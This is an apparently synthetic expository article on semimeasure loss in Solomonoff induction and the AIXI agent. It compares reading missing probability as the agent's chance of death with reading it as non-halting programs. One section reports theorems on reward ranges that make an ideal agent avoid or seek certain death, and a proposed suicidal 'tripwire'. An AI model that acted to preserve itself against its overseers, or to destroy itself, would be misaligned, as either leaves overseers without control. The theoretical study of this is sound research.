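# Semimeasure loss as the probability of death in universal agents

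## How probability goes missing in a universal mixture

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how an agent with unlimited computing power could learn to act well in any environment that a computer program can simulate. Its best-known agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI predicts its next observation by averaging over infinitely many programs. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the difference is called the semimeasure loss.

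Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death. Others regard it as a by-product of the mathematics, a mark of ignorance, or a defect to repair before using the forecasts. All these interpretations start from the same arithmetic, which is older than AIXI and comes from a method of predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later.

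### Measures and semimeasures

Suppose that bits arrive one after another, and let μ(x) be the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string x. Then μ(1) is the probability that the first bit is 1, and μ(10) is the probability that the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. Ordinary probability puts two constraints on these numbers. Every sequence begins with the empty string, so the empty string has probability 1. And a sequence that has begun with x must go on with either a 0 or a 1, so for every x

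μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1).

A function that meets both constraints is a *measure*. The simplest case is the fair coin, which assigns probability 2^−n to each string of n bits and half of that to each of the string's two one-bit extensions.

A *semimeasure* is the same thing with the equalities weakened. The empty string may have a probability below 1, and the extensions of x may together have less probability than x itself:

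ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

The difference between the two sides is the *lost mass* at x. With a larger alphabet, the sum on the right runs over all the symbols. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), the empty string has probability 1, the strings 0 and 1 each have probability 1/4, and from there on the probability of every string is split evenly between its two extensions. Half of the probability is lost at the first step and none later.

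Under a semimeasure ν, the conditional probability that the symbol a follows x is ν(xa)/ν(x). If ν loses mass at x, these probabilities sum to less than one over all symbols a.

### Machines that stop printing

The reason to predict with such an object involves the *monotone machine*, a kind of Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). It reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, so it can never take back a symbol it has printed. It uses a separate work tape for everything else.

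If fair coin flips determine the bits on the input tape, the output is random. A given input of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so the probability that the output begins with x is the sum of 2^−n over all inputs just long enough to make the machine print x, whether or not it prints more afterwards.

The inputs on which the machine prints x fall into three groups. On some, it goes on to print a 0, and these count towards the probability of x0. On others, it goes on to print a 1, and these count towards x1. On the rest, it never prints again, perhaps because it halts or enters a loop that contains no print instruction, and these count towards x but none of its extensions. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter note in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that the probability lost at x is exactly the probability of this last group. It follows that the machine gives a full measure if and only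 if it keeps writing forever with probability one, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues put it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

Probability can go missing even on a machine with only three programs. The machine first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, it runs program A, which prints 1 forever. If the bit is 1, it reads a second bit to choose between programs B and C. B prints 10 and stops, and C prints 1 and stops. If the input bits are fair coin flips, A has weight 1/2 and B and C have weight 1/4 each.

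All three programs print 1 first, so the first symbol is certain. A then prints another 1, B prints a 0, and C prints nothing more. The mixture predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 and a 0 with probability 1/4, so 1/4 is missing. If the second symbol is 1, only A still fits the data, and no probability is missing from then on. If it is 0, only B still fits, and since B also prints nothing more, the mixture assigns no probability to any further symbol.

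### The universal prior

Solomonoff's predictor works like this toy, but with every program in it. A *universal* monotone machine first reads a code that identifies some other monotone machine and then imitates that machine on the rest of the input. The *Solomonoff prior* M(x) is the probability that a universal machine, given coin flips, prints a string that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over the shortest programs p whose output begins with x,

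where |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit of length halves the weight of a program, so most of the weight lies on simple explanations of the data.

Nobody can compute M(x) exactly, but one can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and adding 2^−|p| to a running total whenever a new program p prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). Nobody can tell at any stage how much remains to be added, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print at the next one. A function that some program can approximate in this way is called *lower semicomputable*. Apart from a technicality about the empty string, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the semimeasures that monotone machines produce.

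Levin's route to a universal predictor was to mix these semimeasures directly. List all of them, give each one a positive weight, and add them up:

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), with the weights summing to at most 1.

Mathematicians had long known that such a *universal mixture* agrees with the Solomonoff prior up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that the universal mixtures and the Solomonoff priors are the same class, again leaving the empty string aside. The missing probability is therefore the same whether one thinks of random programs on a single machine or of a weighted mixture of forecasters. The mixture has to include forecasters whose probabilities sum to less than one because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can pick out the programs that yield proper measures.

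In the toy mixture the loss appears at two strings and nowhere else. In a universal mixture it appears at every string, and Wood and colleagues have a short argument for this. Let x have length n, and take any program p whose output begins with x. Put in front of p a fixed piece of code together with the shortest description of the number n, so that the longer program runs p until it has printed n symbols and then stops. This new program prints x and nothing more. It is longer than p by a constant number of bits plus K(n), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of n, which is the length of the shortest program that prints n. Since every program behind M(x) has a stopping twin of this sort, the share of probability that goes missing after x satisfies

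(M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1)) / M(x) ≥ c · 2^−K(n)

for some constant c above zero. The bound depends on how long x is and not at all on what it contains. It is higher at lengths with short descriptions, such as a million, than at an unremarkable length of similar size. It is only a lower bound, though, and the constant may be tiny, so the argument settles that the loss is never zero without settling how large it is.

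A predictor can be as powerful as M without losing mass at every step. Wood and colleagues take a universal semimeasure and alter its start so that each first bit has probability exactly 1/2. The result still gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other lower semicomputable semimeasure gives it, which is the property that the convergence proofs use. But it loses nothing at the first symbol, so it cannot be a universal mixture. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the intuition that a machine that always begins by printing a bit cannot imitate a "silent" machine that never prints. The loss at the first step comes from mixing over all machines, including silent ones, and good prediction does not require it.

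The predictions are harder to compute than M. The probability of a next symbol is the quotient M(xa)/M(x). As the computation proceeds, the estimates of both numbers increase, so the estimated quotient may rise and then fall, though it does eventually converge. Functions that can be approximated in this way are *limit computable*. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare them to an anytime algorithm. One can stop the program at any time and take its current answer, which will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to know whether it has.

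Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below. Suppose one could. Then another program could write 1s until the approximation shows that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half, write a 0 instead, and repeat this forever. Each run of 1s must end, because the predictor learns every computable pattern, including one that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor should learn it too, but at each of the infinitely many 0s it gives a 1 more than half of the probability.

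Lost mass has the same problem. Suppose B in the toy mixture takes a million steps to print its second symbol. Until then, an observer running the three programs sees both B and C stuck at 1 and would estimate the lost mass there at 1/2. When B prints its 0, the estimate drops to 1/4. However long the observer waits, waiting alone can't show whether C has finished or is merely slow. The forum essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* notes that any approximation of the universal distribution has a gap in addition to the true one, because some programs have not had time to print their next bit.

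### Agents and environments

Unlike a predictor, which only watches, an agent also acts, and its actions may change what it sees next. The theory describes this as a series of rounds, where in round t the agent chooses an action a_t and then receives a *percept* e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The alternating record a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … is the *history*, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far.

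An *environment* ν is the counterpart of a sequence predictor. Given the agent's actions, it assigns probabilities to strings of percepts. Write ν(h) for the probability that the environment answers the actions in a history h with the percepts in h. The actions are inputs here and have no probabilities of their own. Two conditions hold. The environment must be *chronological*, which means that the probability of a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. And for each history h and each next action a,

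ν(h) ≥ Σ ν(hae), summing over all possible percepts e.

This is the semimeasure inequality, applied to each action. It is strict when the environment's program may fail to produce another percept after h and a.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It uses a universal mixture ξ over all lower semicomputable environments, with weight 2^−K(ν) on the environment ν. Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As percepts come in, the weights shift by Bayes' rule. After a history h the weight of ν is

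w_ν(h) = 2^−K(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

and environments that gave the actual percepts a low probability fade. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under ξ, where the expectation runs over the whole discounted future and the formula for it needs some care if the percepts can end.

### Two definitions of the loss

Two quantities go by nearly the same name in this literature, and both papers write them with the letter L. For Wyeth and Hutter the semimeasure loss at a string x is the plain difference

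ν(x) − Σ ν(xa), summing over the next symbols a,

which is the lost mass defined above. Martin and colleagues work with the conditional probabilities instead. What they call the instantaneous measure loss, after a history h and an action a, is

L_ν(ha) = 1 − Σ ν(e | ha), summing over the next percepts e.

The step from one to the other is a division. Since ν(e | ha) is ν(hae)/ν(h), the second formula equals

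L_ν(ha) = (ν(h) − Σ ν(hae)) / ν(h),

that is, the lost mass divided by the probability of having reached h in the first place. It is convenient to keep *lost mass* for the difference and *semimeasure loss* for the quotient. For the toy mixture, which has no actions, the two come out as follows.

| String x | ν(x) | ν(x0) + ν(x1) | Lost mass | Semimeasure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
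| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

At the string 1, the loss is 1/4 whether it is measured from the start or by an observer who has already seen 1, because the sequence was certain to reach that string. At 10, the loss is 1/4 measured from the start but 1 for an observer who has already seen 10, because nothing can follow it. The losses measured from the start (1/4 at 1 and 1/4 at 10) and the probability 1/2 of an endless run of 1s add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that a semimeasure that assigns probability 1 to the empty string corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences together, in which the probability of each finite string is the mass lost there.

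The ratio between the two quantities can grow without limit. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent has two actions. After action 1, the next percept always comes. After action 2, it comes with probability 1/2, and otherwise there are no more percepts. An agent that always takes action 2 faces a semimeasure loss of 1/2 in every round. The lost mass along its history shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and on towards zero, but only because longer histories are less likely.

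For any semimeasure, lost mass shrinks to zero along every infinite sequence, because stopping at different lengths are mutually exclusive events whose probabilities sum to at most one. A theorem that lost mass vanishes in the long run would therefore be trivial, unlike a theorem that the semimeasure loss vanishes. Semimeasure loss is conditional on the history so far, so it is the quantity that matters to an agent part-way through that history and about to choose.

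For the mixture ξ the conditional quantity also has a simple composition. Once the agent has some history behind it, the updated weights w_ν(h) sum to one, and the loss of the mixture is the weighted average of the losses of its members:

L_ξ(ha) = Σ w_ν(h) · L_ν(ha).

In the toy case, after the string 1, A and B have no loss and C has a loss of 1, so the weighted average is 1/2 · 0 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 = 1/4. An agent's semimeasure loss is high when programs with much of the weight fit the history so far but output nothing more.

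Researchers agree on these figures but disagree about what the missing quarter after the string 1 represents. On the death reading of Martin and colleagues, it is the probability that no further symbol will arrive, which for an agent means death. On the non-halting reading, which is close to Sterkenburg's view of semimeasures as "primarily a formal necessity", it is only the weight of program C and carries no information about the world. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to read the quarter as ignorance, meaning probability the programs have left unassigned, so the chance of a 1 lies anywhere between 1/2 and 3/4. Normalizing divides the quarter between the two symbols in proportion to their existing probabilities, which gives 2/3 for a 1 and 1/3 for a 0.

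## Missing probability as the chance that the agent dies

In 2015, Leike and Hutter informally described an environment that stops producing percepts as having "ended". They declined to debate whether an environment could really end, and their proofs did not depend on the answer. A year later, Martin and colleagues, including Hutter, turned this informal phrase into a definition. If μ is the environment the agent is actually in, the agent *dies* at time t when μ produces no percept e_t after a history h and an action a. The probability of this is the semimeasure loss L_μ(ha).

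The reason for the definition is that an agent in this theory is a policy, which is a function from histories to actions. Every history the policy accepts, apart from the empty one at the start, ends in a percept. After acting, the agent therefore cannot act again until it receives another percept. If none ever arrives, the interaction is over. Martin and colleagues use the word "death" in its everyday sense, meaning that the agent sees and does nothing more.

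The definition does not specify a cause of death. Someone may have destroyed the agent's hardware or cut its only input channel, or the world may have ended. Meulemans and colleagues also allow the agent itself to fail. In their framework a policy can be a semimeasure too, and they interpret its missing probability as the chance that the agent fails to act and ceases to exist. The policies of Martin and colleagues always return an action, so in their setting death can only come from the environment. The definition also does not distinguish an agent that has been destroyed from one that waits forever for a reply, because the theory counts rounds, not elapsed time, and a percept that never comes ends the history in both cases.

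AIXI predicts using only the mixture ξ, so on this view L_ξ(ha) is its estimate of the probability that action a will kill it. The accuracy of this estimate depends on what an agent can learn about death from rounds it has survived.

### Any pattern of risk

One strength of the definition is its generality. Suppose we want an agent to face a given probability of death d(ha) after each history and action. Take any measure ρ over percepts, which describes what the agent would see if it could not die, and scale it down:

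μ(e | ha) = (1 − d(ha)) · ρ(e | ha).

The probabilities under ρ sum to one, so those under μ sum to 1 − d(ha), and the semimeasure loss is exactly d(ha). Changing ρ gives a different environment with the same risk of death, so, as Martin and colleagues note, infinitely many semimeasures fit any sequence of death probabilities. If programs can compute both d and ρ, a program can also compute μ, so μ is one of the environments in AIXI's mixture.

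If d is always 0.001, the agent faces a constant background hazard. It survives each round with probability 0.999, and a thousand rounds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If d grows with the length of the history, the risk of death rises over time, as it does with ageing. If d is 1 for one action and 0 for all the others, that action is certain to kill the agent, like stepping off a cliff, and the others carry no immediate risk. All of these environments can be defined without a percept that means "danger" or "dead".

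### Finite and infinite lives

For the death reading to be more than a label, lost mass has to behave like the probability of stopping. It does. Let P be an ordinary probability distribution over sequences that may be finite or infinite, and let ν(x) be the probability that the sequence begins with x. A sequence that begins with x either is x itself or goes on with exactly one next symbol a. These cases exclude each other, so

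ν(x) = P(x) + Σ ν(xa),

where P(x) is the probability that the sequence is exactly x. Move the sum to the other side and P(x) is the lost mass at x. Any process that may stop therefore gives rise to a semimeasure.

As already noted, Wyeth and Hutter proved the converse for semimeasures that give the empty string probability 1. The unique distribution P satisfies

ν(x) = Σ P(xy) + P(infinite sequences that begin with x),

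where the sum runs over all finite strings y, including the empty one. A construction by Meulemans and colleagues makes it easy to see why such a P exists. Add to the alphabet a new symbol ⊥, which stands for "nothing more". After a string x, give ⊥ the mass that was lost there, and let only ⊥ follow ⊥. The finite sequence 10 becomes 10⊥⊥⊥… and every sequence is now infinite. No probability is missing any longer, so the standard theorem that extends a measure from finite strings to infinite sequences applies.

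Lost mass is thus the probability, at birth, that the agent will die exactly at x, and semimeasure loss is the probability that the agent dies at x given that it has reached x.

The earlier semimeasure loses half of its mass at the first step and none later, so P gives the empty sequence probability 1/2 and distributes the other half over the infinite sequences according to fair coin flips. If the symbols are percepts, the agent has a 1/2 chance of never receiving one, and otherwise it lives forever.

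When the agent can act, P and the distribution of lifespans it gives depend on the policy, as they should in a model of danger. In the environment where action 2 cuts off the percepts with probability 1/2 and action 1 never does, an agent that always takes action 2 receives exactly n percepts with probability 2^−(n+1). These probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, so this agent lives forever with probability 0. An agent that always takes action 1 lives forever with probability 1.

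The universal mixture does not quite meet the condition on the empty string, because its weights may sum to less than one. Meulemans and colleagues therefore divide the semimeasure by its value at the empty string, which leaves every conditional probability, and so every semimeasure loss, unchanged.

Researchers often describe semimeasures in these terms. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) allow the output of a monotone machine to be finite or infinite. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a distribution over histories often has a probability gap because the interaction may terminate. Wyeth and Hutter call the view that termination is literally death "mainstream". On this view, each semimeasure in the mixture is a generative hypothesis, which describes a real process that produces the percepts and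 may stop.

The theorem shows that this view is always consistent, but it assumes that ν(x) is the probability that a possibly finite sequence starts with x. P is the only distribution that fits this assumption, so the death interpretation determines every probability. The same numbers can also be interpreted in other ways, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

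### A death state with zero reward

Death can be modeled without semimeasures, as a state that the agent can enter but never leave. Universal agents work with histories instead of states, so Martin and colleagues define the *death state* through a special *death percept* e^d, which consists of an observation o^d and a reward r^d. The agent is in the death state at time t if, from then on, the environment returns e^d with probability 1 whatever the agent does. The agent dies when it enters this state. The choice of r^d matters because it determines how good or bad it is to be dead, but the choice of o^d doesn't, because nothing the agent sees or does can change its situation any more.

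This seems to create a problem, because an environment could contain a death state and also lose probability, so the agent could die in two ways. Martin and colleagues respond that the two are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected reward, provided that r^d is 0.

To see why, we need the formula for the value of a policy. Let γ_k ≥ 0 be the weight of a reward received in round k, with a finite sum over all rounds, and let

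Γ_t = Σ γ_k, summing over all k ≥ t,

be the weight still to come at time t. The *recursive value function* gives the value of a policy π after a history h and an action a as

V_μ(ha) = (1/Γ_t) Σ (γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} V_μ(hae)) · μ(e | ha), summing over all percepts e,

where r_t is the reward contained in e. Substituting the formula into itself again and again turns it into a plain sum:

V_μ(h) = (1/Γ_t) Σ_{k≥t} Σ γ_k r_k · μ(e_t … e_k | h).

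Here the inner sum runs over all strings of percepts from round t to round k, and π supplies the actions. The formula weights each reward by the probability that the agent lives to receive it. (The tail sum Γ_t follows Leike and Hutter. The 2016 paper prints a sum from 1 to t, which appears to be a slip. It does no harm to the theorems, because the inner factors Γ cancel and only the overall scale of the values at time t changes.)

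Now build from μ a second environment μ′ that contains a death state. Its percepts are those of μ together with the new percept e^d, and it obeys these rules:

- As long as e^d has not appeared, each ordinary percept keeps its probability: μ′(e | ha) = μ(e | ha).
- The death percept takes up the missing probability: μ′(e^d | ha) = L_μ(ha).
- Once e^d has appeared, it appears in every later round with probability 1.
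- The reward in e^d is 0.

The percept e^d is the symbol ⊥ with a reward attached. It has to be new, because otherwise an agent could receive it from μ while still alive. The probabilities of the next percept sum to one after any history, so μ′ is a measure and no agent in μ′ can die by semimeasure loss. The policy must also return an action after histories that contain e^d, but it can return any action because none has an effect there.

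Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues states that every policy has the same value in μ and μ′ after any history in which the agent is still alive. The proof goes through the plain sum for μ′ term by term. Each term corresponds to a string of percepts e_t … e_k. If the death percept e^d does not occur in the string, the term is the same as in the sum for μ, because the string has the same probability and the same final reward in both environments. If e^d does occur, the term is zero, because either some later percept is not e^d and the string has probability zero, or the last percept is e^d and the reward r_k is 0. The remaining terms add up to the sum for μ. Since this holds for every policy, the best policy is also the same.

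Suppose that with probability 3/4 an action brings a reward of 1 in every round forever, and with probability 1/4 it brings no percept at all. The action's value is 3/4 · 1 = 3/4 in μ and 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4 in μ′.

### Where the zero comes from

Martin and colleagues conclude from this theorem that semimeasure loss carries an implicit death reward of zero, "even though that value is nowhere explicitly represented". This is correct because the value formula adds up rewards, and rewards are part of percepts. When there is no percept, nothing is added to the sum, which has the same effect as adding zero. The zero does not come from the agent comparing being dead with being alive. Death would still count as 0 if the agent's designers chose rewards between −10 and 10, or between 5 and 6.

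Suppose instead that the death percept carries a reward c. The value of a policy in μ′ is then

V_μ(h) + c · D, with D = (1/Γ_t) Σ_{k≥t} γ_k · (probability that the agent is dead by round k).

D is the expected discounted share of the future that the agent spends dead, and it differs between cautious and reckless policies. With c = −1, the value of the action in the numerical case above drops from 3/4 to 1/2. If the agent could instead get a guaranteed reward of 0.6 in every round, it would choose the risky action when c = 0 and the guaranteed reward when c = −1.

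This also weakens Martin and colleagues' argument that the agreement between two such different formalisms should give us confidence that they capture something general about death. They add in a footnote that if the two had predicted different behaviour, one might worry that the results reflected the choice of model. The two do predict different behaviour for other values of r^d. They agree in the paper because the construction sets r^d to 0, the only value for which the agreement holds in general.

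The equivalence also depends on the recursive formula. Leike and Hutter point out that the original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon used an *iterative value function*, which counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, so rewards earned before death don't count. In one of their examples, an action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The action's value is γ_1/Γ_1 under the recursive formula and 0 under the iterative formula. In the corresponding death-state environment the history never ends, so both formulas give γ_1/Γ_1. Replacing μ by μ′ therefore changes the action's value under the iterative formula, and the equivalence fails.

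A further limit, more important for the interpretation, is that the construction of μ′ uses only the size of the loss, not its cause. Theorem 5 holds whether μ loses probability because a predator may eat the agent or because the program for μ may fall into a loop. It therefore shows that a reward maximizer treats missing probability exactly as it would treat a permanent state without reward, but leaves open whether the missing probability has anything to do with dying. A defender of the death reading could reply that this is enough for predicting behaviour. If an agent acts in every situation as though a certain number were its chance of entering a dead end, then calling that number its estimate of the chance of death is at least a useful description. It also supports the claim by Martin and colleagues that an agent can take death into account without any explicit concept of it, let alone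 one that its designers could find.

### An agent that knows the risks

Martin and colleagues first study how death affects the choices of an agent that does not need to learn. This agent, AIμ, knows the true environment μ and follows the policy with the highest value in it. They assume throughout that after every history at least one action has nonzero value, because otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

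Their Lemma 6 states that certain death has value zero. If L_μ(ha) = 1, the probabilities of all next percepts sum to zero, and since none can be negative, each is zero. Every term in the recursive formula contains one of these probabilities as a factor, so V_μ(ha) = 0. The result holds for every policy and every range of rewards.

Now suppose the rewards are bounded and non-negative, as in the usual definition of AIXI, where they lie between 0 and 1. Then no action can have a negative value. By assumption, some action has a nonzero value, so its value must be positive and greater than the value of certain death, which is 0. Hence AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7).

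The proof depends on this assumption because an agent that can expect only rewards of 0 for the rest of its life has no reason to prefer that life to dying at once, since every action is worth 0. The theorem also covers only *certain* death. Suppose that a safe action brings 0.2 in every round forever, while a gamble kills the agent with probability 1/2 and otherwise brings 1 in every round forever. The safe action is worth 0.2 and the gamble 0.5. AIμ values survival only as a way to collect more reward, so it gambles.

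If rewards are bounded and negative, the preference is reversed. An action that leads to certain death is still worth 0, but any other action is worth less than 0 because it leaves some chance of another percept, and every percept now brings a negative reward. This gives Theorem 8, that AIμ takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available, even if the best alternative is an endless life with a reward of −0.01 per round.

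Death is the agent's only best outcome only if the rewards are strictly negative. Martin and colleagues introduce the result with the word "non-positive", and their standard example is the range from −1 to 0, which includes 0. If an agent with that range can reach a life in which every reward is 0, that life is exactly as good as death, and the agent may choose either.

Together, the two theorems imply that subtracting a constant from every reward can turn an agent that avoids certain death into one that seeks it. This doesn't happen in ordinary reinforcement learning, where every policy collects rewards in every round. Leike and Hutter note that if the environment is a measure, adding a constant to all rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the value of every policy changes by the same amount. If percepts can stop, a policy that dies early avoids the later deductions, because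 the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues write that the range of rewards "parameterises a universal agent's self-preservation drive". Designers could avoid this effect by adding an explicit death state to the environment model and shifting its reward along with the others.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that such a preference for death could serve as a "tripwire", leading an agent to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They warn that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

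## Missing probability as programs that never print again

Martin and colleagues take semimeasures as given and ask what the missing probability could represent for an agent. Sterkenburg starts with why semimeasures are used at all. If a predictor can learn every computable pattern and a program can approximate it from below, it must lose probability somewhere, whatever it is predicting. On this view, the loss doesn't need to correspond to anything in the world, because it would occur even in a world certain to go on forever.

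### No computable predictor learns every pattern

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg gives a short version. A computable predictor is a program that turns the bits seen so far into probabilities for the next bit. For any such predictor, another program can build a sequence by running the predictor at every step and choosing the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is therefore a computable pattern, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

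Laplace's rule of succession, for example, assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1 after n bits, of which k were 1s. The first step is a tie, so the sequence begins with 0. The rule then gives a 1 probability 1/3, so the next bit is 1. That restores the tie, so the next bit is 0. The result is 010101…, a very simple pattern that the rule never learns.

No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. If one could, we could give the first measure on the list the weight 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, and add them up. The measures after the i-th have a total weight of only 2^−i, so a program could compute the sum to any accuracy by ignoring the tail. The sum would also learn every computable sequence, because a mixture learns any sequence that one of its members predicts with certainty, and each computable sequence is predicted with certainty by some computable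 measure. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

The mixture of all computable measures still exists as a mathematical object. It is a proper measure and learns every computable pattern. Its only fault is that no program can compute it.

### How stopping programs escape the argument

Sterkenburg explains Levin's solution by analogy with functions on the whole numbers. If a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input, as f_0, f_1, f_2, …, then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would also be such a function. But g differs from each f_n at input n, so the list would be incomplete.

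If we allow functions that return no answer for some inputs, a program can list them all, because it only has to list all programs. The function g is then on the list, say as number k, and its definition requires g(k) = g(k) + 1. This would be a contradiction if g(k) had a value, but the program for g runs forever on input k.

Monotone machines that may stop printing play the same role for measures. A program can list them all, and the universal mixture built from the list belongs to the class it mixes.

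Such a mixture must lose some mass to be universal. If a predictor gives the empty string probability 1 and never loses mass, its probabilities for all strings of length n sum to exactly 1. If a program can also approximate the predictor from below, we can run it until its estimates for these strings sum to at least 0.999. No estimate is too high, so none can be more than 0.001 too low. The same method works for any other accuracy, so the predictor is computable, and by Putnam's argument it fails to learn some computable pattern. When mass can go missing, the correct total is unknown, so we can't check the estimates this way.

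This is the strongest support for Sterkenburg's view that semimeasures are a formal necessity, but they are necessary only if we want a predictor that programs can approximate from below. Without that requirement, we can use the mixture of all computable measures, which loses no probability. Sterkenburg also finds the mixture's assumption about the data more natural. The requirement also achieves less than one might hope, because programs can approximate only M(x) from below, not the predictions.

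But explaining where a probability comes from does not settle what it is a probability of. The universal mixture also gives some probability to wrong digits of π, because some programs print the correct digits up to a point and then a wrong one. That probability has an equally technical origin, and it is still a forecast about the next digit.

### Why nobody can remove the stopping programs

Wyeth and Hutter rule out the remedy of filtering from the mixture every machine that may stop printing. No algorithm can do this. For any ordinary program q, we can build a monotone machine that runs q one step at a time, prints a 1 after each step and stops if q halts. This machine prints forever exactly when q never halts. An algorithm that could pick out the machines that print forever would therefore solve the halting problem, deciding whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved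 impossible in 1936.

A more cautious filter might keep only the machines that some fixed system of axioms can prove to print forever. If the system proves only truths, every machine the filter keeps does print forever. But the mixture of these machines is then computable, so it fails to learn some computable sequence, and the filter must have excluded every machine that prints this sequence. A time limit has the same problem. If the filter prints a 0 for any machine that has printed nothing for a million steps, no probability mass goes missing, but the machines that needed longer now give the wrong output. Any filter that a program can run either keeps some machines that stop printing or loses some that never would.

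### Halting, looping and delay

In the toy mixture, waiting alone could not show whether program C had finished or was merely slow. A program that has finished may have halted or may be stuck in a silent loop, and the lost mass is the same in both cases. Becher, Daicz and Chaitin recall in *A Highly Random Number* (2001) that Turing called a machine "circular" if it prints only finitely many symbols, whether it gets stuck or keeps moving without printing. Solomonoff called the missing case "undefined" in *The probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution* (2008). The procedure in that paper is to find an input that makes the machine print x, then supply further random bits until the machine prints a 0 or a 1, which may never happen.

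An observer who can look inside the machine can sometimes tell that a program will never print again. This is clear if the program has halted, or if the machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same contents on its work tape, without printing or reading new input. But a silent computation can also run forever without repeating itself. Consider a program that prints a 1, then checks the even numbers from 4 upwards, and prints a 0 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program never prints again, but an observer can only establish this by proving the conjecture, not by watching the program run.

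An observer can therefore confirm that another symbol comes by waiting for it, but in general can't confirm that none will. This limits what anyone can compute about the loss. The programs that have halted so far after x give a lower bound on the lost mass at x, which rises as more halt. But the bound never includes the programs that loop forever without printing, and no other method can close the gap for every string.

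No program can approximate the lost masses at all strings from below. Each run of the universal machine either stops printing after fewer than n symbols or prints at least n, so the lost masses at all strings shorter than n and the probabilities M(x) of all strings of length n add up to 1. If a program could approximate the lost masses from below, it could do the same for every term in this sum and stop once the estimates added up to nearly 1. M would then be computable and would fail to learn some computable pattern, which contradicts its universality.

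### The total probability of a finite output

The lost mass summed over all strings is the probability that the universal machine prints only finitely many symbols. If we interpret the loss as death, this sum is the probability, before seeing any data, that a plain sequence ever ends.

Becher and colleagues compared a version of this number with Ω, which Gregory Chaitin introduced in 1975 as the probability that a universal machine halts. The digits of Ω are *random* in the sense that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n of them. Anyone who knew those n digits could also work out which programs of up to n bits halt. Even so, a program can approximate Ω from below by running all programs and counting those that halt.

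No program can list the circular programs in this way. Becher and colleagues show that a machine with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts, can. For each program and each time t, the machine uses the oracle to check whether a search for output after t would ever succeed. If it would not, the machine adds the program to the list. They also prove that the probability of finite output is random even for machines with such an oracle, so it is even harder to compute than Ω.

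Their result covers only runs in which the machine reads finitely many input bits. The monotone machines that define M can read infinitely many, and *Random Reals and Possibly Infinite Computations. Part I* (Becher and Grigorieff, 2005) extended the theorem to them.

In *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016) determined which numbers can be the probability of infinite output for a universal monotone machine. These are exactly the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 that are random relative to a halting oracle and that a program with that oracle can approximate from above. Adding a fraction such as 1/10 to such a number preserves both properties, as long as the result is below 1. The probability of infinite output can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on the universal machine. The paper also shows that the value for one machine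 may not help compute the value for another, whereas any machine's Ω is enough to compute every other machine's.

This somewhat favours the non-halting reading. M's initial forecast of whether the world will end can take almost any value, depending on the choice of programming language, so it reflects the language more than the world. But M's other early forecasts also depend on the language. Solomonoff regarded this dependence as a strength, because the choice of language can express what the user already knows.

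### Campbell's third outcome

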